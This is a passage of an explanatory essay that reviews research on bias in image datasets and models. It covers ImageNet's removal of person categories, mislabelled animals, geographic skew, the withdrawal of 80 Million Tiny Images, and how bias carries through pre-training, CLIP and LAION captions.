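Most of these words were supposed to have passed a test of how easily people can picture them. They passed because a word like "friend" or "daughter" readily brings someone to mind. Luccioni and Crawford conclude that the team took a measure from psychology that does not fit the task, and the team largely concedes this in its own remarks about "daughter". The two also object more broadly that labelling anyone's identity from a photograph is wrong in itself, an objection that would apply to a better list too.

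Luccioni and Crawford say that the category "rapper" contains only images of Black men, whereas Yang and colleagues' workers marked dark skin in 66.4% of a sample of 100. The two findings may be compatible, because the workers recorded skin colour on a three-step scale, and many Black people could fall under "medium". But Luccioni and Crawford do not say how they checked every picture, so it is safer to conclude that Black men make up most of the category. The clean-up left this stereotype in place because the word "rapper" is inoffensive and easy to picture.

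### Pictures that survived under another name

Deleting a category did not always delete its photographs, because copies filed under other categories stayed. ImageNet's makers had collected pictures separately for each category, so the same photograph could appear in several. The 2011 version has about 14.2 million entries but only about 12.8 million different pictures.

Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from 1,424 of the old labels still in the 2021 version under other labels, equal to about 2.5% of the number removed. Some now have a better label, such as pictures from "songstress" that are now under "singer", which is accurate and leaves out the singer's sex. Others have a worse one. Pictures from "cover girl" are now under "G-string" and pictures from "lover" under "bosom", so women who once appeared in a category for people now illustrate a garment or a part of the body.

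These remaining categories also show the limits of checking only the person subtree. "G-string" and "bosom" are not categories for people, so neither the students nor the workers reviewed them. Yang and colleagues had warned that people also appear in pictures of pets, household objects and sports, and that much work remained there. They expected the problem to be smaller in those branches but did not measure it.

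### Blurred faces

The team's next project dealt with people who appear by chance in ImageNet-1K. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 pictures and then had Mechanical Turk workers correct the results. In 50 pictures from the category "gorilla", for example, the detector had marked 32 human faces that were not there, and the workers reduced these errors to seven.

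ImageNet's makers found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the pictures. By category, the share of pictures with faces ranged from 97.5% for bridegrooms to 0.1% for the rock beauty, a tropical fish. Faces were also common in categories for objects. More than 90% of the volleyball pictures had at least one.

The team then trained several kinds of network on the original pictures, on copies with blurred faces and on copies with a grey patch over each face. Hiding the faces lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Networks trained on the altered pictures also did about as well as the others when the team adapted them to four new tasks, including classifying faces.

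Blurring gives people some privacy, but others may still recognise them by their height or clothes. It is also optional, since ImageNet's website offers both the blurred and original versions, and it covers only ImageNet-1K. Luccioni and Crawford found thousands of identifiable people, including children, in the 2021 version of the full dataset.

### Who uses the cleaned version

Removing categories from a dataset has little effect if people go on training with the old one. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in timm, a popular library of ready-made image models, all of them pre-trained on some version of ImageNet-21K:

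| Version used for pre-training | Models |
|---|---|
| Google's copy of the 2011 version, with two extra categories | 32 |
| The 2011 version | 24 |
| Microsoft's copy of the 2011 version | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P, a reduced version without the smallest categories | 2 |
| The cleaned 2021 version | 1 |

The figure of one in 65 is somewhat unfair to the developers, because many of the models predate the cleaned version. But of the 20 models from 2022 or 2023, only MViTv2 used it.

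The suspension of downloads may have contributed to this. For more than two years, anyone who wanted to train on the full dataset needed an existing copy. By the time the cleaned version appeared, Google and Microsoft had their own copies, and other people were sharing the old files. Developers also like to compare a new model with earlier ones trained on the same data, which gives them a reason to keep using the old version.

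The makers' defence that few people used these categories may hold for research about people. But a model pre-trained on all of ImageNet-21K learns to choose among all its categories, so almost every model in the survey had been trained to distinguish those in the person subtree, whether or not its developers were interested in them. The survey doesn't show whether this affects what the models do after developers adapt them to other tasks. It also doesn't cover commercial systems, whose training data Luccioni and Crawford couldn't inspect.

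Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed but suggests that the old version is still more popular. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, directs users of its software to the official website and to the 2021 version's file. But *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025), a paper on a new kind of image model, describes pre-training on the 22,000 categories of "ImageNet-22k", a common nickname for the 2011 version. The paper's figure of about 16 million images, however, matches neither version. In December 2025 Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, still offered a reduced copy made from the 2011 files.

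The best available count comes from Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets*, a list of copies that work with the timm library. In March 2026, it showed 4,930 downloads in the previous month for a copy of the full 2011 version, about seven times the total of 692 for three copies based on the cleaned version (189, 194 and 309). Both versions are equally easy to find on the site. However, the figures count downloads rather than people, and they cover only one website. They leave out everyone who downloads from ImageNet itself, where the cleaned version is the only full one available.

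The latest official version of the full dataset on the list is from 2021. Some people who have the cleaned version do not know that anyone cleaned it. One user who uploaded a copy to Hugging Face noted that "for some reason" it had about 19,000 categories instead of 21,000.

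## Is the problem limited to ImageNet's categories for people?

ImageNet's pictures of animals and household objects have faults too, though these are seldom insulting. Many of the animals are mislabeled, and a large share of the photographs come from the United States. The category names in other datasets also came from WordNet. One of these datasets, 80 Million Tiny Images, had slurs among its category names until its makers withdrew it in 2020. The makers of some face datasets instead wrote their own short lists of categories, which deliberately sort people by sex and race.

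### Mislabelled animals

Whether a photograph shows a kit fox is a matter of fact that an expert can usually settle. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) recruited 20 such experts to check the wild animals in ImageNet-1K, which account for 269 of its 1,000 categories. The experts checked the 50 pictures per category that researchers use to measure a program's accuracy, 13,450 in all. One to three experts judged each picture independently. The majority decided, and a tie counted in favour of ImageNet's label.

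Even so, 12.3% of the pictures did not show the animal named. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half of the pictures were wrong. Some of the bad categories had simple explanations:

| Category | Wrong pictures | What most of them show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the species of Europe, Africa and Asia) | 90% | American goldfinches |
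| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles, sitting on leaves |

The black-footed ferret is rare and nocturnal, so a search for its name mostly returns pictures of pet ferrets. A search for "kit fox" can also return young foxes of other species, because "kit" means a young fox of any species. Members of the public were hired to confirm the pictures, and someone who has never seen a black-footed ferret has no reason to reject a picture of a pet ferret.

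The 99.7% accuracy reported for mammals and vehicles in 2009 seems to contradict this, since ferrets and foxes are mammals. The two checks covered different pictures. But if the earlier checkers were not zoologists, they would have made the same mistakes as the workers, and their figure would partly measure how well non-experts agree.

Some of the problems came from WordNet. The experts found 11.5% of the categories unclear, and 11.9% overlapped with another category. For example, a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, but ImageNet-1K has separate categories for the two, so a program that correctly calls a meerkat a mongoose is marked wrong.

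The choice of animals also favours some parts of the world. Twenty-five of the bird categories each refer to a single species. Of these species, 60% live in the United States and 48% in Europe (some live in both), compared with 8.4% and 5.0% of all bird species. Broader categories have a similar slant. The pictures under "jay" all show jays, but like those under "Bahamian", they are unrepresentative, because 62% show the blue jay, a North American bird and one of 49 jay species.

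Whether the choice of species matters depends on what the dataset is for. Luccioni and Rolnick also object that ImageNet-1K has 93 categories for mammals and only 27 for insects, although scientists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species. Few users would want a list in proportion to those numbers, with more than 160 insects for every mammal. The evidence about "jay" is a stronger objection, because a program that has learned the word mainly from blue jays may well fail to recognize a green jay, whatever it is used for.

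### Photographs from a few countries

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, looked for the same kind of skew across whole datasets. They used web addresses and surrounding text to infer which country each picture came from. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could place came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. In Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures released in 2016, the American share was 32%, but the shares from India and China were just as small as in ImageNet. The pictures they could place may not be typical of the rest, though only a very large error would remove a gap of this size.

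To see how the skew affected a classifier, Shankar and colleagues asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures from their own communities that matched certain labels. The workers could not find pictures for some labels, such as "infielder", a baseball position. For "bridegroom" they found men dressed for Indian weddings. A classifier trained on ImageNet was far less likely to recognise these men as bridegrooms than the men in ImageNet's own test pictures, and it often labelled them "chain mail" instead. When the team used a technique that marks the parts of a picture a classifier relied on, it highlighted the man's face in every case they examined, so the clothes may not explain the errors.

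"Bridegroom" later got a perfect score for imageability, but Americans and Indians picture different things. The experiment may even understate the problem, because the workers used web searches that rely partly on image classifiers, and such searches tend to return pictures that programs already recognise.

For *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used pictures from Dollar Street instead of web searches. A team of photographers took the pictures in 264 homes in 54 countries, and the dataset includes each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. DeVries and colleagues dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", leaving 117. They tested five commercial image-recognition services and one network trained on public data. An answer counted as correct if human annotators thought any of the program's five best guesses matched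 the label.

All six systems did better in richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. Microsoft's guesses for soap in a Nepalese home were "food", "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich". IBM's guesses for soap in a British home included "soap dispenser".

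DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. The datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers usually start from a list of English words. When the team searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. Translating the queries, as ImageNet's makers did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because an object without an English name still has no category.

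The study does not show that ImageNet caused the gap, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of the commercial services. Part of the gap may also come from Dollar Street's own labels. Its makers named some objects by their use, so pots and pans used to keep things cool in a poor home can be labelled "refrigerator". A program that labels one a "pot" is correct, but an annotator may mark it wrong. Even ordinary object names can carry assumptions about how people live. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a straw mat labelled "bed" and adds separate labels for an object's function and its ordinary name.

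Better models have not removed the difference. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) reports that advances on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much progress on standard tests as on pictures from around the world, and that the best models nearly tripled geographic disparities. In *STAMP* (2026), a study of how models perform on unfamiliar data, accuracy again rose more for high-income homes than for low-income ones. The supply of pictures is also still uneven. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Basu, Bahl and colleagues traced 48% of samples from three newer datasets of captioned pictures to the United States, Britain and Canada, and 3.8% to Africa.

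### People in the pictures of objects

Pictures of objects often have people in them. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, tried to count the people in ImageNet-1K by running existing face-analysis programs on it. One program detected 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. This was a large undercount, since the later face-blurring study found faces in roughly 240,000 pictures, or 17% of the total.

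The program classified nearly three-quarters of the people as men, and its average age estimate was about 26 for the women and about 33 for the men. Among musical instruments, the pictures of harps, cellos, oboes, flutes and violins skewed most towards women, while those of drums, banjos, trombones, trumpets and saxophones skewed most towards men. This matches old Western stereotypes about which instruments women and men play, although there is no reference to either sex in the category names.

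These figures are rough. Two programs' estimates of how many people appeared in each category correlated closely (r = 0.97), but their estimates of the balance of the sexes (r = 0.72) and of age (r = 0.57) correlated less well. Prabhu and Birhane also acknowledge a moral paradox in their method, because they consider it unscientific to infer gender from appearance.

They then looked for pictures that nobody should have put in a dataset. They used a program that rates sexual content to find where to look, which led them to five categories of swimwear, underwear and short skirts. Five volunteers went through about 7,000 pictures by hand and all agreed on 61 (the paper also gives the number as 62). Some were pornographic or showed exposed private parts, and others were taken up women's skirts or secretly on beaches. Twenty-four of the beach pictures were in the category "bikini".

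That is a tiny share of more than 1.3 million pictures, but it is a minimum, because the volunteers concentrated on the most likely categories. The harm to each woman also doesn't depend on how many others there are. Using face-search websites, Prabhu and Birhane were able to identify women in categories like these, including teachers and medical professionals. The clean-up of the person subtree could not have caught these pictures.

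### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane had a more visible effect on a different dataset. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes a collection of 79,302,017 pictures from the web, stored at 32 by 32 pixels and "loosely labeled" with 75,062 nouns from WordNet. Each label was the search term that had brought up the picture. ImageNet's makers paid workers to reject bad matches, but the Tiny Images procedure was automatic. Torralba and his colleagues estimated that 23% of the pictures, or about 18 million, had people in them.

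Prabhu and Birhane searched the category names for slurs and counted the pictures under each. Nearly 2,000 pictures were filed under one racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other categories labeled people with accusations of sexual crimes. Prabhu and Birhane call this inheritance the "WordNet effect". They found it again in Tencent ML-Images, a set of 18 million pictures, which still used at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's makers had judged unsafe. Prabhu and Birhane describe these 1,593 categories as hard to picture, but the hard-to-picture categories were a separate group. The network that DeVries and colleagues tested alongside the commercial services was trained on Tencent ML-Images.

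By 1 July 2020, the makers of Tiny Images, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University, had taken it offline. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020) reprints their explanation. They apologised for the derogatory categories, which they said came from using WordNet's nouns automatically. They wrote that the dataset was too large and its images too small for anyone to be sure of finding every offensive one. They said they would not put it back online, and they asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

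It is clearer who prompted this withdrawal than who prompted the changes to ImageNet. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, dates the withdrawal to the release of a draft of Prabhu and Birhane's paper. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* calls it a direct result of the research, which the foundation had helped to fund. The dataset's makers wrote that the problem had been "brought to our attention". Prabhu and Birhane give part of the credit to press coverage of the draft.

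The makers went further than Prabhu and Birhane had recommended when they withdrew the dataset. The two researchers had called for removing the offensive categories, as ImageNet's makers had planned to do, and argued that large datasets should stay open so that outsiders can examine them. Deleting the slurs from the list would have been easy, since slurs can be identified without looking at the pictures, but it would have left offensive pictures in other categories, which were the makers' main reason for withdrawing the dataset.

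### What CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 inherited

Two popular datasets made from Tiny Images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, can still be downloaded from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. He made them with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton before he and Hinton won the ImageNet competition. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures in ten categories of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has 600 pictures in each of its 100 categories, which include "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman".

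Neither dataset used the slurs as labels. Krizhevsky and his colleagues chose short lists of everyday words, paid students by the hour to reject pictures that didn't fit, and checked every label themselves. CIFAR-10 avoided most of the problem because it has no categories for people, so a person could appear in it only by chance.

CIFAR-100 inherited more, since its categories for people contain 3,000 pictures, and nobody had asked those people for permission. The students also drew on pictures found with narrower WordNet terms, such as "frigate" and "ocean liner" for "ship". WordNet's narrower terms for "woman" include insults, so some of the 600 pictures of women may have entered Tiny Images under one, though their present label, "woman", would still be accurate. Krizhevsky provides a file that matches the CIFAR-100 pictures to their places in Tiny Images, so someone with an old copy of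 Tiny Images could check.

### Face datasets with lists of their own

UTKFace contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with an age, a gender and a race. Like JAFFE, a dataset of posed facial expressions, it uses a short list of categories that its makers wrote themselves. They allowed two genders, male and female, and five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others".

The list is a poor classification, even though a search for offensive terms would find none in it. Indians are Asian, so two of the categories overlap. "Others" gives everyone a place, which ImageNet's person subtree did not, but the people in it have nothing in common except that they fit none of the other four categories. A classifier trained on the list has no label for people whose race is unknown, because labeling someone "Others" is also a claim about that person.

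Crawford and Paglen compare UTKFace to the racial classification of apartheid South Africa. In both cases, somebody else decides a person's race by looking, but unlike an apartheid classification, a UTKFace label does not determine where anyone may live.

IBM had a better reason for classifying people in Diversity in Faces, since it wanted its software to work on more kinds of faces. Its researchers considered age, gender and skin colour too coarse to describe how faces vary, so they added measurements of the face and skull. Crawford and Paglen object that nineteenth-century scientists used skull measurements to argue that white people were superior.

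That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make every measurement of a head racist. The distance between two points on a face is a fact that anyone can check, unlike the claim that it reveals intelligence. Such measurements might help engineers find which faces their software fails on, without assigning anyone to a race. The guessed gender labels and the source of the photographs were weaker points. Prabhu and Birhane list Diversity in Faces among the datasets that their makers deleted after investigations into the use of Creative Commons pictures. A Creative Commons licence covers the copyright in a photograph, but it doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to be measured.

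### Different causes, different repairs

In nearly all these datasets, somebody labelled a picture without asking the person in it or consulting an expert on the animal. The causes differ, however, and so do the possible repairs. Tiny Images got its slurs from a dictionary, and its makers could have deleted them. To recognise an Indian bridegroom or a Nepalese bar of soap, a program instead needs pictures from more places, and sometimes a category that doesn't assume everyone lives the same way.

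More pictures would not fix UTKFace's treatment of race, because its makers would still sort the people in them into the same five groups. They wrote that short list themselves, so they have less of an excuse than the makers of ImageNet, who could plausibly have overlooked "kleptomaniac" among nearly 22,000 names.

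## Does the bias reach the models in use today?

Image models in use today do show social bias, but nobody has traced much of it to ImageNet's categories for people. Bias can reach a model in three ways, and one model can be affected by all three. Engineers may start from a model pre-trained on ImageNet and keep some of what it learned. Users may give a model a biased list of names to choose from. Developers may replace the taxonomy with captions copied from the web, which include whatever people wrote beside their pictures.

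### What stays in a model after its categories are gone

Most layers of a network trained on ImageNet turn a picture into an embedding, a list of a thousand or more numbers that summarises what the picture looks like. The final layer turns the embedding into a score for each category name. An engineer who adapts the network to another task usually replaces the final layer and keeps the rest. If the new task is finding cracks in machine parts, the network can no longer label anyone a "kleptomaniac". But the layers that were kept were trained to distinguish that category from thousands of others, so the embeddings may still reflect it.

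Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested the embeddings of two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, for social bias. Both models had learned from the pictures in ImageNet-1K without labels. iGPT learned by predicting each pixel of a picture from the ones before it. SimCLRv2 learned to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of the same picture, such as cropped and blurred versions.

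Their test is a version of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect, for example, men with careers and women with family. Steed and Caliskan replaced people's reaction times with cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two embeddings are. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each picture of a person, they calculated:

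association = average similarity to career pictures − average similarity to family pictures

They then compared the men with the women:

d = (average association for men − average association for women) ÷ standard deviation of all the associations

Suppose the average association is 0.10 for men and 0.02 for women, and the standard deviation is 0.13. Then d is about 0.62, the value the researchers found for iGPT. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They tested whether chance could explain a result by shuffling the pictures between the two groups and counting how often the shuffled groups differed by more than the real ones. Brackets in this table mark results that chance could easily explain.

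| Association tested | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant ones | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 0.44 | (−0.10) |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Light skin with pleasant things, dark skin with unpleasant ones | 1.26 | (−0.19) |

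At least one model showed a human-like bias in eight of the 15 tests. Steed and Caliskan used a lenient threshold, counting any result that would occur by chance less than one time in ten. With two models and 15 tests, chance alone would produce about three such results. They got 13, so the overall pattern is real, but some individual results are unreliable. The weapons test used only six pictures of people from each group. In another test, of whether the models associated pleasant things more with White people than with Black people, they found no bias with six pictures per group but a large one in iGPT with 40 per group (d = 1.16).

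Neither model saw a label, so both must have learned these associations from the pictures, for example from men appearing more often in offices and women in homes. The person subtree wasn't involved either, since ImageNet-1K has only three categories for people. The category list did affect which pictures were in the dataset, because a picture was included only if a search engine returned it for one of the category names. Steed and Caliskan also cropped ten computer-generated portraits below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. In 52.5% of the results for women, the new body wore a bikini or a low-cut top, while 42.5% of those for men showed a suit or other work clothes. "Bikini" is one of ImageNet-1K's categories, so the list may have contributed to the result for women.

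### Whether further training removes the bias

Engineers adapt a pre-trained model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data for that task. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pre-training tend to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data does not contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the new dataset could correct it, often with almost no loss of accuracy.

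Engineers can reduce the bias if they know what to look for, but it persists if they do nothing. Few will know what to look for, because most public models come without a description of their biases.

*Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) is more relevant to the person subtree because it covers Google's BiT-M, which was trained on ImageNet-21K with its labels. BiT-M had strong gender associations before fine-tuning and kept them afterward, while ResNet18, a much shallower network, mostly took on the biases of the new dataset. But CLIP, which was trained with captions, also kept its associations, so the scale of the pre-training may matter more than the categories.

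In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Luccioni claims more broadly that biases from ImageNet's misogynistic and racist categories pass into later uses such as predictive policing. The essay gives no data for this, and the fine-tuning studies tested research models, not police systems.

### ImageNet's place in newer models

Paglen writes in *How to See Like a Machine* (2026) that ImageNet "remains the default training set for numerous contemporary models" (quoted in Cothrel, 2026, *Trevor Paglen’s “How To See Like a Machine” Shows and Tells*). The survey of 65 models can't show whether this is true, because it included only models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Meta's DINO models, which produce general-purpose embeddings for other systems, are better evidence. They learn from pictures without labels but still depend heavily on ImageNet.

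Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, list everything in the training set:

| Source | Pictures |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | 14,197,086 |
| Web pictures that resemble those in ImageNet-21K | 56,788,344 |
| Web pictures that resemble those in ImageNet-1K | 40,997,344 |
| All other sources | 30,126,612 |
| Total | 142,109,386 |

Nearly four-fifths of the pictures came from ImageNet or were included because they resembled pictures in it. The figure for ImageNet-21K is within 40 pictures of the makers' count for the 2011 version, so Meta almost certainly used the uncleaned dataset, including its 1.18 million pictures from the person subtree. Meta's software also found four similar web pictures for each ImageNet picture, so about 5.9 million pictures, or 4% of the total, were included because of the person subtree. None of them carried a label such as "debtor", but somebody's decision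 to search for debtors still helped determine which pictures were used to train the model.

The successor drew on a much larger pool. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe selecting 1,689 million pictures from about 17 billion on Instagram. Even so, one training step in ten used only ImageNet-1K. At 4,096 pictures a step, the model was trained on each of those pictures about 320 times in the first million steps. Siméoni and colleagues also included ImageNet-21K but don't say which version. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises both DINO models' heavy reuse of test datasets, which may make the models fragile on unfamiliar pictures. It recommends using web pictures with as little selection as possible.

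Paglen is therefore right that many models still learn from ImageNet. But "default" is too strong for the whole field, because most models that connect pictures with language learn from captioned web pictures. Siméoni and colleagues mention two such models that trained on more than 40 billion pairs of pictures and text, about 2,800 times the number of pictures in ImageNet-21K. A model that uses ImageNet's pictures also doesn't necessarily use its category names. Cothrel also mistakenly says that ImageNet powers facial recognition.

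Hackworth (2026), in *Artist Trevor Paglen’s new book offers timely take on technology’s hijacking*, writes that ImageNet's biases "now infect" the digital systems that shape our world. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reports tests in which Meta's researchers gave several models photographs of people and counted the non-human and crime-related labels. The model trained on ImageNet with labels produced the most of both, for every gender, skin tone and age group. SEER, which had learned from Instagram pictures without labels, gave the most labels that recognised people as people. ImageNet's labels could explain the gap, but the models had also learned from different pictures, which could explain it just as well.

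Oquab and colleagues ran a similar test on DINOv2. They gave it a new final layer with 619 categories from ImageNet-21K and ran it on 2,955 pictures of people who had reported their own gender, skin tone and age. They counted a label if it was among the top five and had a probability of at least 10%. No group got non-human labels, and crime-related labels appeared only twice, both times because the background contained something like prison bars.

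So a model can learn from the pictures in the person subtree without labelling people as criminals, at least when it chooses among these 619 names. Other biases remained. Among the Dollar Street pictures of household objects, DINOv2 was right on 89.7% of those from Europe and 74.0% of those from Africa.

### When the user writes the list

In January 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which changed who decides on the categories. CLIP has two networks, one that turns pictures into embeddings and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on pictures and the text that accompanied them online, adjusting both networks so that a picture and its own text got similar embeddings.

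This makes zero-shot classification possible, in which a model sorts pictures into categories that the user names in words, without training on examples of them:

1. The user types a list of names, such as "dog", "cat" and "fish".
2. The text network turns each name into an embedding.
3. The picture network turns the picture into an embedding.
4. The program calculates the similarity between the picture and each name, converts the results into probabilities and returns the most probable name.

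Nobody has to collect or label any photographs. But the forced choice remains, because the last step normally uses softmax, the same formula that produced the label "convict" for a man in a field. Deleting the names in the old person subtree from ImageNet does not stop a user from pasting them in and having something like ImageNet Roulette running in minutes.

OpenAI's researchers tested how much the list matters. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes, they had CLIP classify 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The list had 14 ordinary names, one for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. To these the researchers added "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", as well as "animal" and the names of three apes. A short follow-up by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021),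 in *Evaluating CLIP*, gives the results by race:

| FairFace group | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Black people received non-human labels almost twice as often as any other group, which repeats an old racist insult. Contrary to the stereotype, White faces received crime-related labels most often, possibly because people who write captions seldom mention that somebody is white. The label "White" would then match a white face only weakly, and "criminal" could beat it with a modest score. Neither paper tests this explanation.

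The researchers noticed that people under 20 were the most likely to get crime-related or non-human labels, so they added "child" to the list and ran the test again. Among children aged 3 to 9, the share with such a label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. Among those aged 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and among people in their thirties it hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%).

The model, its weights and the photographs stayed the same in this experiment, so the extra name must have caused the difference. CLIP had apparently labeled many of the children as criminals or animals because the list had no good name for a child. But the list alone can't explain why Black people received non-human labels at a higher rate, because it was the same for every group. That disparity must come from something CLIP learned, or from differences between the photographs.

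A strict threshold for showing labels can also hide bias that is still in the model. OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP official pictures of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the labels for both men and women were mostly "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

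The CLIP figures are best read as a stress test, because the researchers supplied the insulting names themselves and few real users would ask a program to choose between "Latino woman" and "thief". The figures also date from 2021, and later models have done better on part of the test. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of selecting training data, repeated the test with its own models and found that the probability of a non-human label was at most 0.1% in every group. However, one of these models misclassified 20.7% of Black men in FairFace as women.

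### Captions in place of categories

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers have studied a public substitute, LAION-400M. It contains about 400 million pictures with text, which the organisation LAION took from a crawl of the web in 2021. The text is mostly alt text, the descriptions people add to web pages for readers who can't see the pictures. The words didn't come from a dictionary and weren't checked by paid workers. A program kept the pairs that CLIP rated as a match, so CLIP's biases helped to select the data for new models.

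LAION-400M has no taxonomy, but Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, still found racist slurs, pornography, and pictures and text about rape in it. ImageNet's makers can find an offensive category on a list and delete it, but in LAION an offensive word may be anywhere in hundreds of millions of captions, and a caption can demean someone without using an offensive word.

Filtering only partly helps. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and Prabhu (2023) examined a filter that rates images for sexual and other unsuitable content. Traces of hateful text remained even at strict settings, because the filter checked only the image, and a harmless image can have a hateful caption.

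LAION next released a set of more than two billion pairs. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and Han (2023) used a program that detects hate speech to compare the English-language part of the new set with LAION-400M. The proportion of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in the larger set, so the increase in size had not diluted it.

They then gave the same portraits to models trained on each dataset, with "criminal" among the possible labels. Models trained on the larger dataset were twice as likely to assign that label to Black women, and five times as likely to assign it to Black men, as models trained on the smaller one.

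In a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models trained on the two datasets. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced that as datasets grow, models become more likely to classify Black and Latino people as criminals. That was true of the larger models, but the smaller ones improved with more data. The comparison shows that collecting more data is not enough to remove the bias. It can't show that size itself makes the bias worse, because the two datasets also differ in content.

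These studies measured the captions and the models separately. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) connected the two in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their software found about 200 million people pictured large enough to classify and recorded each one's apparent gender and race. It classified about 42% as men and 35% as women. Among those whose race it could guess, white people were by far the largest group, about four times as numerous as Black people.

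Girrbach and colleagues next searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole dataset:

| Group | Change in share among pictures with crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

When a caption contains a crime word, the person shown may be a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than a criminal. A model trained on these pairs of images and captions cannot easily distinguish these cases, and in its training data Middle Eastern people appear with crime words about three times as often as would be proportional to their numbers.

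Finally, Girrbach and colleagues checked whether the captions predict what models do. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained the word. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of women or men, using nearly the same formula as Steed and Caliskan. The two measures were closely correlated (0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures). They also had two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, draw each kind of person at least 100 times where possible. The correlation for these pictures was 0.80.

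Girrbach and colleagues conclude that simple counts of how often each gender appears with a word predict 60–70% of the variation in these models' gender bias between words, such as why a model associates one occupation with women more than another. This is strong evidence that the captions and pictures affect the bias, but it is a correlation, since nobody retrained the models on altered data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures of non-white people had captions containing the words.

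To measure bias in a dataset without categories for people, Girrbach and colleagues had to reintroduce them, sorting everybody into two genders and seven racial groups by appearance. When two people labelled the same sample by hand, they agreed about race only moderately (a score of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers acknowledge the problem and release these labels only on request. They also took their test words from WordNet's vocabulary, which the dataset itself did not use.

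### Models from 2025 and 2026

The versions of Stable Diffusion in that study date from 2022, so the result is better evidence of how bias passes from data into a model than of what the newest generators draw. Current research concentrates on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in sentences. The user no longer needs to supply a list of names, and the model can use any word in its vocabulary, which makes bias harder to count than in a program with a fixed list.

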